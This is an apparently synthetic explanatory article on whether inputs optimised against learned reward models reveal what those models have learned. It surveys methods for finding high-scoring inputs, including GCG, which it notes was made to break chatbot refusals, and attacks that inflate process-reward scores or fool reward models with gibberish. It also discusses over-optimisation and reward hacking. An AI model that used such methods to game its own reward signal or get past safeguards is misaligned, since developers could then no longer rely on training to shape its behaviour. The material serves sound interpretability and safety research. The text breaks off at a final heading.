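# Whether inputs optimised against a learned reward model reveal its features

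## Reward models and the question of what a high-scoring input shows

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour (a chatbot's answer, a summary, an image, a second or two of a simulated robot moving) and outputs a single number. Developers fit it to human judgements, so that the number should be high for behaviour people would approve of and low for behaviour they would not. They use human judgements because many goals are hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to deep neural networks, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to state that goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but a person can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

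A search can build or pick the inputs that a trained reward model scores highest, called optimised inputs here. They seem to offer a quick way to see what the model has learned. If polite answers get the highest scores, the model has presumably learned to score politeness. But nonsense can also get the highest scores, and researchers disagree about how much either finding reveals. Much of the disagreement stems from how a reward model learns to assign scores.

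### From comparisons to scores

People mostly supply comparisons rather than scores, because they find it easier to be consistent that way. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better; a typical answer took three to five seconds. On a set of simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 such answers nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, the team trained a simulated robot to do backflips. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 65,000 comparisons. They took a language model, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained the whole model to predict which of two summaries a person would choose. The design was still in use in 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade*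 described a reward model of this kind built on a language model with 72 billion parameters.

A comparison yields a choice, though, and the network has to output a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and takes the chance that a judge picks A over B to be A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score, as Lambert (2025) sets it out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the share depends only on the difference between the scores. For two answers A and B with scores a and b:

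P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of a − b, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as a − b increases. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings estimating the chance that one beats the other.

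Suppose somebody asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains how air scatters sunlight, answer B says the sky reflects the sea, and a partly trained reward model scores them at 2.0 and 0.5. Their strengths are exp(2.0), about 7.39, and exp(0.5), about 1.65, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is 7.39 out of 9.04, or 0.82.

Training minimises the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picked A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If the person picked B, it is −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and the pair pushes on the network's weights about four and a half times as hard. Once the reward gap in favour of the person's choice reaches 4, the loss is down to 0.02 and the pair has almost no effect on the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, calls this procedure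 logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. The loss also depends only on the pairs in the dataset. The network still outputs a score for an input unlike any of those, but no comparison has directly corrected that score. Researchers hope that what the network learned from the pairs carries over to such inputs.

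Reward models often predict human preferences on kinds of text they were not trained on. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained only on Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, it agreed with the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

### The reward model as a training target

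A reward model is usually used to train another system, called the policy. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward model to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can produce worse agents. If the reward model scores a bad answer too highly, the error might cause only one wrong prediction in a test of pairs, but in training it can lead the policy to produce similar answers repeatedly.

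Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with differing amounts of optimisation, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, the labellers' judgements diverged from the reward model's scores, until high scores went with summaries that people liked less. This is usually called over-optimisation. The standard way to limit it is to add a penalty that grows as the policy's output departs from that of the language model it started from, partly to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

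Lambert gives two examples of what over-optimisation can lead to. A policy may learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, or it may repeat rare tokens (the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text) that happen to raise the score. These seem to be different kinds of failure.

### One word, every word

When answers are very short, a computer can score all of them, so finding the highest-scoring input doesn't require a clever search. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten openly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model, and ranked them by score.

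One small reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2, scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity". The word "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, ranked a little lower. Slurs and words for violent crime ranked at the bottom. A second model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest. It scored ".assertFalse", a fragment of programming code, lowest and "homosexuals" second lowest.

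The one-token answers in these lists are probably unlike the inputs the reward models were trained on (out of distribution), because people who compare chatbot answers mostly compare sentences and paragraphs. Probably no labeller ever compared a lone ".assertFalse" with a lone "freedom". Christian and colleagues, with some care, read the lists as evidence of what the models are like. They find the "freedom" model more individualistic and the "LOVE" model more affective, and they attribute the code scraps at the bottom to training for helpfulness. But an extreme score on such an input could reveal something the model learned, or only how the network happens to behave on inputs unlike those in its training comparisons.

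### Three senses of "meaningful"

Part of the trouble is that people who call an optimised input meaningful can have any of three claims in mind.

People who say that a high-scoring input reveals a reward model's features may mean that it explains how the model scores ordinary inputs. If "LOVE" scores highest because the model scores emotional warmth highly in general, then warm paragraphs should outscore equally good cold ones. Christian and colleagues found that, across the vocabulary, words with positive sentiment do score higher on this question. This is some support for the explanation, but it covers only one-word answers.

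They may instead mean that a high-scoring input predicts what a system trained against the model will come to do. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model for the video game Pong using only comparisons from the beginning of training. The agent that maximised it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. If a search for the reward model's highest-scoring play had turned up such a volley, it would have been a useful warning. But the prediction can fail even for an input with a very high score, because a policy that starts from a fluent language model and is penalised for departing from it may never produce the string that a search finds.

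Or they may mean that the input matches what people value. To check this, Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million pairwise judgements from visitors to EloEverything, a website where users rank things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. They report some alignment, but also that the models systematically marked down references to minority groups.

An input can be meaningful in one of these senses and not in the others. Michaud, Gleave and Russell give the clearest example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which they describe as the first application of neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. Their reward model scored an agent moving about a small grid towards a goal square. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise, and the model's output matched it closely in ordinary play. But when they made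 a grid with no goal, the model gave it a score close to 1. It had learned roughly the rule "0 if a goal is visible, otherwise 1", which works in ordinary play because an agent standing on the goal hides it.

The empty grid explains the model's ordinary scores very well, since it exposes the rule behind them. It does not match what anyone wanted, since the agent has reached nothing. And it was a poor guide to what training would produce. Policies trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals, because no move available to the agent could clear the grid of goals. The authors add that if the grid held an object that erased the goals on contact, the learned reward would send the agent straight to it. (This model learned by regression on the true reward and not from human comparisons, and the authors made the empty grid by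 hand without any search. Neither fact affects the point.)

### Learned and still unwanted

The summary-writing experiments show a different confusion. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate for a separate group of people. When the edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

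Length affects the model's scores on ordinary summaries, with no search involved, so the model has learned it as a feature, even though people do not want length for its own sake. Some of the bias may have come from the labels, since a longer summary can cover more of the post and the human figure drops as well. Michaud and colleagues illustrate how a reward model can pick up such a feature with the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A reward model fitted to the driver's behaviour may attach the reward to braking while the light is on, though the light is not why the driver brakes.

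A *learned feature* is a property of inputs that the reward model picked up in training and that affects its scores on ordinary inputs, whether or not people value it. A *spurious feature* is a learned feature that people do not value in itself, such as length. An *artefact* is a pattern in an optimised input that gets a high score because of the search, or because of the model's behaviour far from its training data, and that does not explain scores on ordinary inputs. An *exploit* is any input with high predicted reward that people would judge poor, whatever the cause.

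Lambert's long, confident answer is then an exploit that probably rests on a learned feature. His string of rare tokens is also an exploit, but whether it is an artefact depends on whether those tokens also raise the score in normal text, which can't be determined from the string alone. How the model scores ordinary inputs settles whether a pattern is real or an artefact. People must judge separately whether the pattern is wanted, and the two answers can combine in any way. It is easy to mistake an ugly result for a glitch, or to take an appealing one as evidence that the model has learned something good. The low score for "homosexuals" is repellent, but Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training data, where words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the answers that labellers rejected. If they are right, it is an unwanted learned feature. "Felicity" is a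 charming answer but could still be an artefact.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that synthesises behaviour with the highest predicted reward and shows it to a user. The user can mark down bad behaviour, and the reward model can train on the correction. The method relies on high-scoring inputs being informative about the model. But it also includes an adjustable penalty for unrealistic behaviour because, according to the paper, the results can otherwise be incomprehensible to the user and unlikely to occur where the agent will work.

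There are three views of what an input optimised against a reward model shows. The first is that it shows what the model has learned, perhaps in exaggerated form. The second is that it is mostly an artefact of the search and shows little about how the model scores anything a person would ordinarily write or do. The third is that a high score on a bad input is itself a fact about the reward model, and matters to anyone who plans to train against it, even if it explains no ordinary score.

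## How high-scoring inputs are found

Christian and colleagues found "LOVE" by scoring every candidate and sorting the list. Few kinds of input allow this. A photograph or a paragraph has too many possible versions to score them all, so a search has to start with some input and improve it. The result depends partly on the reward model and partly on how the search changes the input and on the strength of the prior, which is whatever keeps the search near realistic inputs.

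### Climbing the gradient

The oldest method comes from work on image classifiers. For every pixel of an image, a computer can work out how fast a network's output would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights. Activation maximisation freezes the weights and adjusts the input instead. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of such methods, write it as one step, repeated many times:

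new input = old input + ε × (gradient of the output at the old input)

Here ε is the step size, which the researcher picks by trial and error. With a reward model, the output is the predicted reward. The search usually starts from random noise and stops when the output passes a threshold or the steps run out. The search requires the network's weights to compute the gradient. It may also stop at a local maximum, where no small change raises the output even though a very different input would score higher.

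Without added constraints, the method tends to produce noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" although a person can make out nothing in it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute part of the noise to layers in image networks that shrink the image by skipping across it, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They add that running the optimisation for long enough will usually show some of what the network detects, though noise dominates the picture.

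The usual remedy is to change what the search maximises:

predicted reward − λ × implausibility

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward the search trades for realism. For images, the implausibility term may penalise extreme pixel values or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Some researchers instead blur the image slightly at every step, which has a similar effect. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale it before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. All of these methods only roughly approximate realism. For example, Olah and colleagues point out that a penalty on fine detail also discourages genuine edges.

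Preconditioning changes the direction of the search's steps without changing the objective. The objective's peaks stay the same height, but the search may reach a different one.

### One reward function, two best inputs

A made-up reward model shows how much a prior can matter. Suppose it looks at only two properties of an answer: x, the warmth of its tone, and y, its use of some rare symbol. Both are departures from the average answer, and the search may set each anywhere between −10 and 10. The predicted reward is

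r = x + 3y

Ordinary answers differ much more in warmth (standard deviation 1) than in their use of the symbol (standard deviation 0.1), and the two vary independently.

Without a prior, every step moves y three times as far as x, until both reach their limits at x = 10, y = 10. The reward there is 40, and 30 of those points come from the symbol. Anyone who took this input as a description of the model would conclude that the model mainly rewards the symbol.

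Now add a penalty. If both properties follow a bell curve, minus the logarithm of an answer's probability is x²/2 + 50y², plus a constant that makes no difference to the search. With λ = 1, the search maximises

x + 3y − x²/2 − 50y²

At this maximum, both slopes are zero, so 1 − x = 0 and 3 − 100y = 0. The best input is x = 1, y = 0.03. Its reward is 1.09, of which the symbol contributes 0.09, or about 8%.

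Both searches use the same reward function. The symbol's share of the variation in ordinary scores is also 8%, because the symbol contributes a variance of 3² × 0.1² = 0.09 and warmth contributes 1. So the penalised search gives a fair account of how this model scores ordinary answers, and the free search gives a poor one. The match is exact only because the reward is linear and the penalty describes ordinary answers correctly, and neither is likely to hold for a real reward model. The free search does correctly show that the function adds three points for each unit of the symbol, so a policy that could use the symbol heavily in its answers would score higher.

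When the penalty is minus the log of a probability, λ sets how much more a less probable input must score to be chosen over a more probable one. With λ = 1, an input that is ten times less probable must score 2.3 points more, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2.3 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds that people prefer that input. With λ = 0.5, the required lead is 1.15 points, or odds of about three to one.

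### Searching through a generator

Hand-made penalties can remove noise, but they don't make a picture hang together. Nguyen and colleagues describe images with pieces of bell pepper scattered all over them, since adding another patch of shiny green skin is an easy way to raise the score. Their own remedy was to stop editing pixels. They trained a generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic image, and searched for the best code:

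h* = the code h that maximises a(G(h)) − R(h)

G(h) is the image that the generator produces from the code h, a is the output under study, and R is a mild penalty that keeps the code within its usual range. At each step, the computer generates the image, scores it, and passes the gradient back through the scoring network and then the generator to the code. An image for that classifier has 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers, while the code has 4,096. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, which makes the images more coherent.

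The method can find only inputs that the generator can produce. In the two-property example, a generator limited to answers within three standard deviations of the average could not produce one with y = 10. Its best answer would be x = 3, y = 0.3.

Researchers now run this kind of search against reward models trained on people's judgements of images. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) uses four of them, including PickScore, which was trained on paired comparisons. Its two generators turn random noise into a picture in one step, so the noise serves as the code. The search runs for 200 steps with one generator and 50 with the other. After every step, the method moves the code back to something that looks like random noise, because the generators learned to work from noise.

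That precaution matters because a generator can still produce unnatural pictures. *MIRA* (2025) reports that searching the noise for reward alone often gives harsh, oversaturated pictures with high scores. It also shows that a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different picture, and argues that the penalty should therefore apply to the pictures. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), a search without a penalty kept raising a score for visual appeal while the scores from two reward models not used in the search fell. Those two scores held up when the search included the paper's own penalty, which applies to the noise. Constraining the noise can therefore help a good deal, even if it guarantees nothing about the picture.

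### Searching over behaviour

For a robot or a game-playing agent, the input is a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations (states) and the actions that lead from one to the next. An unconstrained search might produce impossible trajectories, such as a car jumping across a lake. Trajectory optimisation therefore uses a learned model of the environment, which estimates how probable each next state is, given the current state and action.

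The method of Reddy and colleagues has three stages. An agent first wanders about at random, and the researchers fit the environment model to what happened. The search then looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model and J(τ) is, in the simplest case, the sum of the predicted rewards along the way. Reversing the sign of J gives the behaviour that the reward model scores lowest. Where states are images, the search works on compressed codes, and a decoder finally turns the result back into something a person can watch.

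With λ = 0, the search can set each state freely, whether or not any action would lead there. At the other extreme, written as λ = ∞, it sets only the starting state and the actions, and the environment model determines the remaining states.

One experiment used λ = 0 in a simple navigation task on a square map, where the agent could move at most 0.01 units per step. With this setting, the search could place the agent's next position anywhere on the map. The first high-reward positions it found clustered in the far upper right corner. The reward model had been trained on neutral positions at the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal, and it had extrapolated past the goal. An agent limited to such small steps from its starting point would have taken a long time to reveal this.

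Impossible jumps were less useful in a car-racing game, where each trajectory lasted 50 steps. Even with a large λ, the first version of the search produced sequences that made no sense to a viewer. Each sequence had to start from a real situation, and the search needed limits on how it could choose later states. With those restrictions and λ = ∞, the highest-reward trajectory showed a car driving down the road and taking a bend.

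All of this uses gradients through both the reward model and the environment model. If a simulator doesn't supply gradients, a search that uses only scores can replace this method, according to the paper.

### Why text is harder

Exhaustive scoring, the method that found "LOVE", scores every candidate on a finite list and needs no gradients. It is the only method here that is certain to find the highest and lowest scores on the list, and it also gives every score in between. The only prior is the choice of list. A full vocabulary includes emoji, stray whitespace and scraps of code, so it constrains the search very little. A list of real answers constrains it more, but real answers tend to combine several properties. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a top-scoring photograph of a bird on a branch, which doesn't show whether the network responds to the bird or to the branch.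 Similarly, a high score for a long, polite and correct answer doesn't show which of those properties the reward model responds to.

The trouble is how fast the list grows. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are

- 128,000 answers of one token,
- 128,000² ≈ 16.4 billion answers of two tokens,
- 128,000³ ≈ 2.1 million billion answers of three tokens.

A computer that scored 10,000 answers a second would finish the first group in 13 seconds, the second in 19 days, and the third in more than 6,600 years.

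Images have even more possible versions, but a search can move smoothly among them. If the gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the score, the search can brighten it slightly and check again. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way. A language model does convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search can climb the gradient there, but it usually finishes at a point between tokens that corresponds to no text. Rounding to the nearest real token often ruins the result. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) notes that this strongly degrades prompts optimised as unconstrained embeddings.

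In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, on flawed solutions to competition maths problems. In one model, adding a single optimised embedding to the end of each solution raised the scores substantially. Such an embedding can't appear in real text, so they next added 100 positions and gave each one a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. A penalty that grew during the search forced each position to settle on one token. On eight flawed solutions, the average score rose from 0.11 to 0.95.

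Their penalty has the same form as the one for images but a different effect. It pushes the search towards real tokens but does nothing to make them form a sensible sentence.

### Swapping one token at a time

The other approach works with real tokens throughout. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) traces it from an algorithm called HotFlip, through AutoPrompt, to greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. Researchers published GCG in 2023 as a way to find strings that make chatbots answer requests they were trained to refuse. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to find text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model. One round goes roughly like this:

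1. Take the current string and compute a gradient for every possible token at every position. This gives a quick estimate of what each swap would do.
2. At each position, keep the few hundred most promising tokens.
3. Make a batch of new strings, each with one random swap from those shortlists.
4. Run the new strings through the network and keep the best.

The fourth step is needed because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The gradient estimate is good enough to shortlist replacements but not to choose the best one.

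Thompson and colleagues kept eight strings of 12 tokens at a time, made 32 variants of each and ran 300 rounds. They therefore scored 76,800 strings, fewer than the number of one-token answers possible with a vocabulary of 128,000. With so few strings tested, nobody knows how much higher the best possible string would score. The search often gets stuck on a string that no single-token swap improves, though changing two tokens together might. Over 60 runs from different random strings, the highest activation they found for one unit ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a low score from one run is weak evidence that no high-scoring string exists. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) also treat getting stuck as a main obstacle, and report better results when a separate search first finds a good starting string.

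Plain GCG has no prior. Thompson and colleagues add one by subtracting λ times the average surprise of the string's tokens, as a language model measures it. Since they had no good rule for choosing λ, they gave each of their eight strings a different value and reported the whole range. When they looked for text that would make "dog" the next word, the range ran from "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which is nearly English, to a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. The jumble had a much stronger effect on the model and was about 200 times as improbable per token. (The language model has to divide text into the same tokens as the network under study, or the gradients can't be combined.)

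Christian and colleagues changed GCG to push a reward model's score up or down. The search only swaps tokens, so the answer stays the same length as its starting string, which might be "x x x" or an ordinary sentence. On very short answers, the original algorithm tended to cycle through the same candidates, and they needed a later variant to prevent this. For the "greatest thing ever" question, the best three-token answer they found scored 9.4 on the small Gemma-based model, compared with 4.6 for "LOVE".

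### Training a policy to search

The last method trains a policy to write high-scoring inputs instead of editing existing ones, much as developers train a chatbot. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, have the policy write eight answers to each prompt and compare each answer's score with the group's average. The algorithm then makes the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. It uses only the reward model's scores, not its gradients.

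Training a policy takes far more compute than a single GCG run, but the trained policy can also produce high-scoring answers to new prompts. Training has a built-in prior towards fluent text, because it can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes, and a policy that starts out fluent will mostly try fluent answers. The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model strengthens this prior. Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty and changed the set-up so that the search would move away from ordinary language, and it found gibberish with very high scores. Tiwari and colleagues also trained policies on reward scores, but those policies kept to natural-looking text.

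### What each method needs

Anyone who can download a reward model can use all of these methods, because they can compute gradients from the weights. Someone who can only submit text and get back a score is mostly limited to scoring a list of texts or training a policy.

| Method | Search space | Prior | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the input | Pixels or other continuous values; embeddings for text | None, or a penalty on noise, extreme values or improbable inputs | Gradients |
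| Ascent through a generator | Codes that the generator turns into inputs | The generator, usually with limits on the code | Gradients through the reward model and the generator |
| Trajectory optimisation | Sequences of states and actions | A learned model of the environment, weighted by λ | Gradients through both models, or scores alone with a slower search |
| Exhaustive scoring | A finite list, such as a vocabulary | The choice of list | Scores |
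| Greedy coordinate gradient | Token strings of fixed length | None, or a language model's measure of fluency | Gradients and scores |
| Training a policy | Whatever the policy can learn to write | The starting model, often with a penalty for leaving it | Scores |

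## The case that optimised inputs show what a reward model has learned

Real answers that score highly usually combine several properties, so they can't show which one caused the high score. Olah and colleagues argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which dealt with image classifiers, that optimising an input addresses this problem because it separates what causes a network's response from what merely accompanies the cause in the data.

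### Causes and their companions

A made-up reward model shows how this works. Let p be an answer's politeness and l its length, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The predicted reward is simply

r = p

so length has no effect. But real answers with p = 2 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations longer than normal, and a reader of the top-scoring answers could easily conclude that the model rewards length. A gradient search avoids this mistake. The reward has a slope of 1 along p and 0 along l, so a search that starts from an average answer raises its politeness and leaves its length alone.

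A prior can bring the mistake back. Suppose the search subtracts a penalty equal to the answer's negative log probability, as in the earlier example of warmth and a rare symbol. Polite answers are usually long, so a very polite answer of average length is improbable, and the best input is now p = 1, l = 0.8. The penalty did not cause this mistake in the earlier example because warmth and the symbol varied independently. Olah and colleagues describe the same trade-off for images. Stronger constraints make the inputs more realistic and more connected to real use, but may bring back the misleading correlations that weak constraints avoid.

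In one example, they optimised an image for one unit of a classifier and got eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together, with an added term that pushed the images to differ. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur, which suggested that the unit detected that texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

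So the first optimised image was misleading because it showed only one version of what the unit detects, not because it was noise. The case for optimised inputs depends on them suggesting hypotheses that then hold up on ordinary inputs, as the fur hypothesis did, but not every image has to be self-explanatory.

### A score with a known meaning

A reward model's output has a known purpose, which is to score answers higher when people would choose them. Researchers have to guess what a unit in the middle of an image classifier detects, because nobody assigned it a meaning. If the reward model's training succeeded, its highest- and lowest-scoring answers are its estimates of what people would like most and least.

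A reward model's output is also convenient to maximise because it is a raw score. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising a classifier's raw score for a class than by maximising the probability of that class. One explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to make every other class less likely. A reward model has no competing classes to suppress.

Each reward model's scale is arbitrary, so scores from different models can't be compared directly, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes in its evaluation of social bias in 27 models. Researchers can still compare which answers each model ranks highest and lowest, because the order doesn't depend on the scale.

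The extremes also matter because developers train policies to raise the score. A follow-up to the one-word study, by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gives the formula that this training approximates:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first scored it 3.36 and "Love" 2.67. With β = 1, training against that model would multiply the odds of answering "freedom" rather than "Love" by exp(0.69), or about 2. The highest-scoring answers get the largest boost, but an answer the starting model almost never gives may still be rare after training.

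### Ten models and one question

The ten reward models in the one-word study all came from RewardBench, a leaderboard that tests reward models on pairs of ordinary answers. They were built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama and ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever, eight of the ten gave their highest score to some spelling of "love". The other two scored "LIFE" and "freedom" highest. There were more than 100,000 candidates, so this much agreement is not a coincidence, although models with the same base could also share the same quirks.

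One developer trained both the small "LOVE" model and the "freedom" model on the same preference data, yet their other top answers differ in the same way as their first choices. The Gemma-based model ranks "wonder", "hope" and "bliss" near the top, and places "miraculous" above "miracle" although the question asks for a thing. The Llama-based model ranks "imagination", "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Slurs and violent words are at the bottom of the Gemma-based model's list, which Christian and colleagues read as a sign of training for harmlessness.

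Some lists are harder to interpret. One Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters ranked "LOVE" first and an end-of-text marker second. Its top twenty also included ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException", which are fragments of programming code. A reader who treats "LOVE" as a value but ignores the code is relying on their own idea of what a value looks like.

There is some evidence that the one-word rankings are related to how the models score ordinary text. Christian and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the vocabulary. The best predictor of similarity they found was how close the two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, which uses ordinary answers. Together with whether the models had the same base, it accounted for 80% of the variation. But ten models make only 45 pairs, and the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in nine of them.

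If vocabulary rankings mostly follow whatever RewardBench measures, they could be a poor guide to how a model scores moral questions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that a 27-billion-parameter model with the second-highest RewardBench score, 94.0, scored only 0.65 and 0.66 on two tests of moral judgement, far below a smaller model from the same series.

### Asking for the worst thing

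A better test is to change the question. If "LOVE" scored highly only because of a glitch in how the network handles that token, it would probably score highly for almost any question. Christian and colleagues therefore also tested each model with prompts asking for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever, and compared the scores with two lists of words that human experts had rated by sentiment. One list marks words as positive or negative, and the other gives their ratings on a scale from −5 to 5.

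The scores for "best" closely matched those for "greatest". For "worst", negative words scored higher than positive ones. The models also tended to distinguish more finely among words that suited the question. In eight of the ten models, scores for "greatest" rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, but the corresponding effect for "worst" appeared in only five. So the scores depend on whether a word's meaning suits the question, which is hard to explain if the scores are artefacts.

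However, neither ranking is simply the reverse of the other. Let b be a token's score as the best thing and w its score as the worst. The difference b − w picks out answers that suit only one of the questions. For several models, "happiness" and "kindness" are at one end and "war" and "slavery" are at the other. One model's largest difference was for "pizza". The sum b + w picks out answers that score well or badly on both questions. "Depends", "subjective" and "impossible" have high sums, and each is a reasonable, if evasive, reply to either question.

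"Sonder" also scores highly as both the greatest and the worst thing ever. If the model had simply learned to approve of the feeling the word describes, it should give "sonder" a low score as the worst thing. Its place near the top of the "greatest thing" list more likely comes from something else about the word.

In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested many more wordings, using 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They looked at 263 words from a list psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. *Agency* words concern a person's own goals and abilities, such as "success" and "skills". *Communion* words concern relationships, such as "friends" and "love". On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The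 differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

The very highest scores told much the same story. On average, the top ten tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. Someone who saw only the top ten would have correctly guessed how the two families differ over the longer list of words. This is the kind of match that the case for optimised inputs needs. (The follow-up traces the difference to the language models on which the reward models were built.)

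A second word list, covering the moral concerns of care, fairness, authority, loyalty and sanctity, gave a more mixed result. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the prompt asked for something good or something bad. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both kinds of prompt. Only the difference for care clearly reversed. With positive prompts alone, all of these differences would have looked like differences in values, such as greater respect for authority in Llama-based models.

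### Comparing the models with people

Christian and colleagues scored about 7,500 items from the website EloEverything to compare the scores with human judgements. On the website, 12,515 users had compared the items in pairs. Many items have names of several words, so the prompt asked for the greatest "single thing, person, or concept".

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time:

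τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ between a model and the users was 0.29, and values ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means that the model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The average τ between two models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order.

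The models therefore agree with one another considerably more than they agree with people. If each model simply added its own random errors to human judgements, one would expect the opposite, because two sets of errors would separate the models from each other and only one would separate each model from people. Much of the disagreement with people must be common to the models. Some of it is easy to see in individual items:

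| Item | Users' rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The models gave high ranks to emotional and inner experience instead of nature and technology. Five of them put "Unconditional love" first. Christian and colleagues suggest that a network that learns about value only from text may miss what matters to people with bodies, such as breathing. Two other models had stranger top-ranked items, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for the other. No other model put either of these first, so they could well be quirks of single networks.

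Agreement was weaker at the bottom of the users' ranking than at the top. The average τ was 0.19 among the 100 items that users rated highest and 0.08 among the 100 they rated lowest. Users put the Holocaust last, but most of the models, including some that do well on RewardBench, ranked it considerably higher. A model's highest-scoring items may therefore show what people value more reliably than its lowest-scoring items show what people reject.

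None of this settles whether optimised inputs reveal what a model has learned, since the model may have learned features that people don't value. The human ranking is also a rough standard. The site's users are volunteers and may not be representative. They also saw pictures that the models did not. The site asked which of two items they ranked higher but didn't say by what measure, and some items had appeared in only six comparisons.

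### Why the names of groups score low

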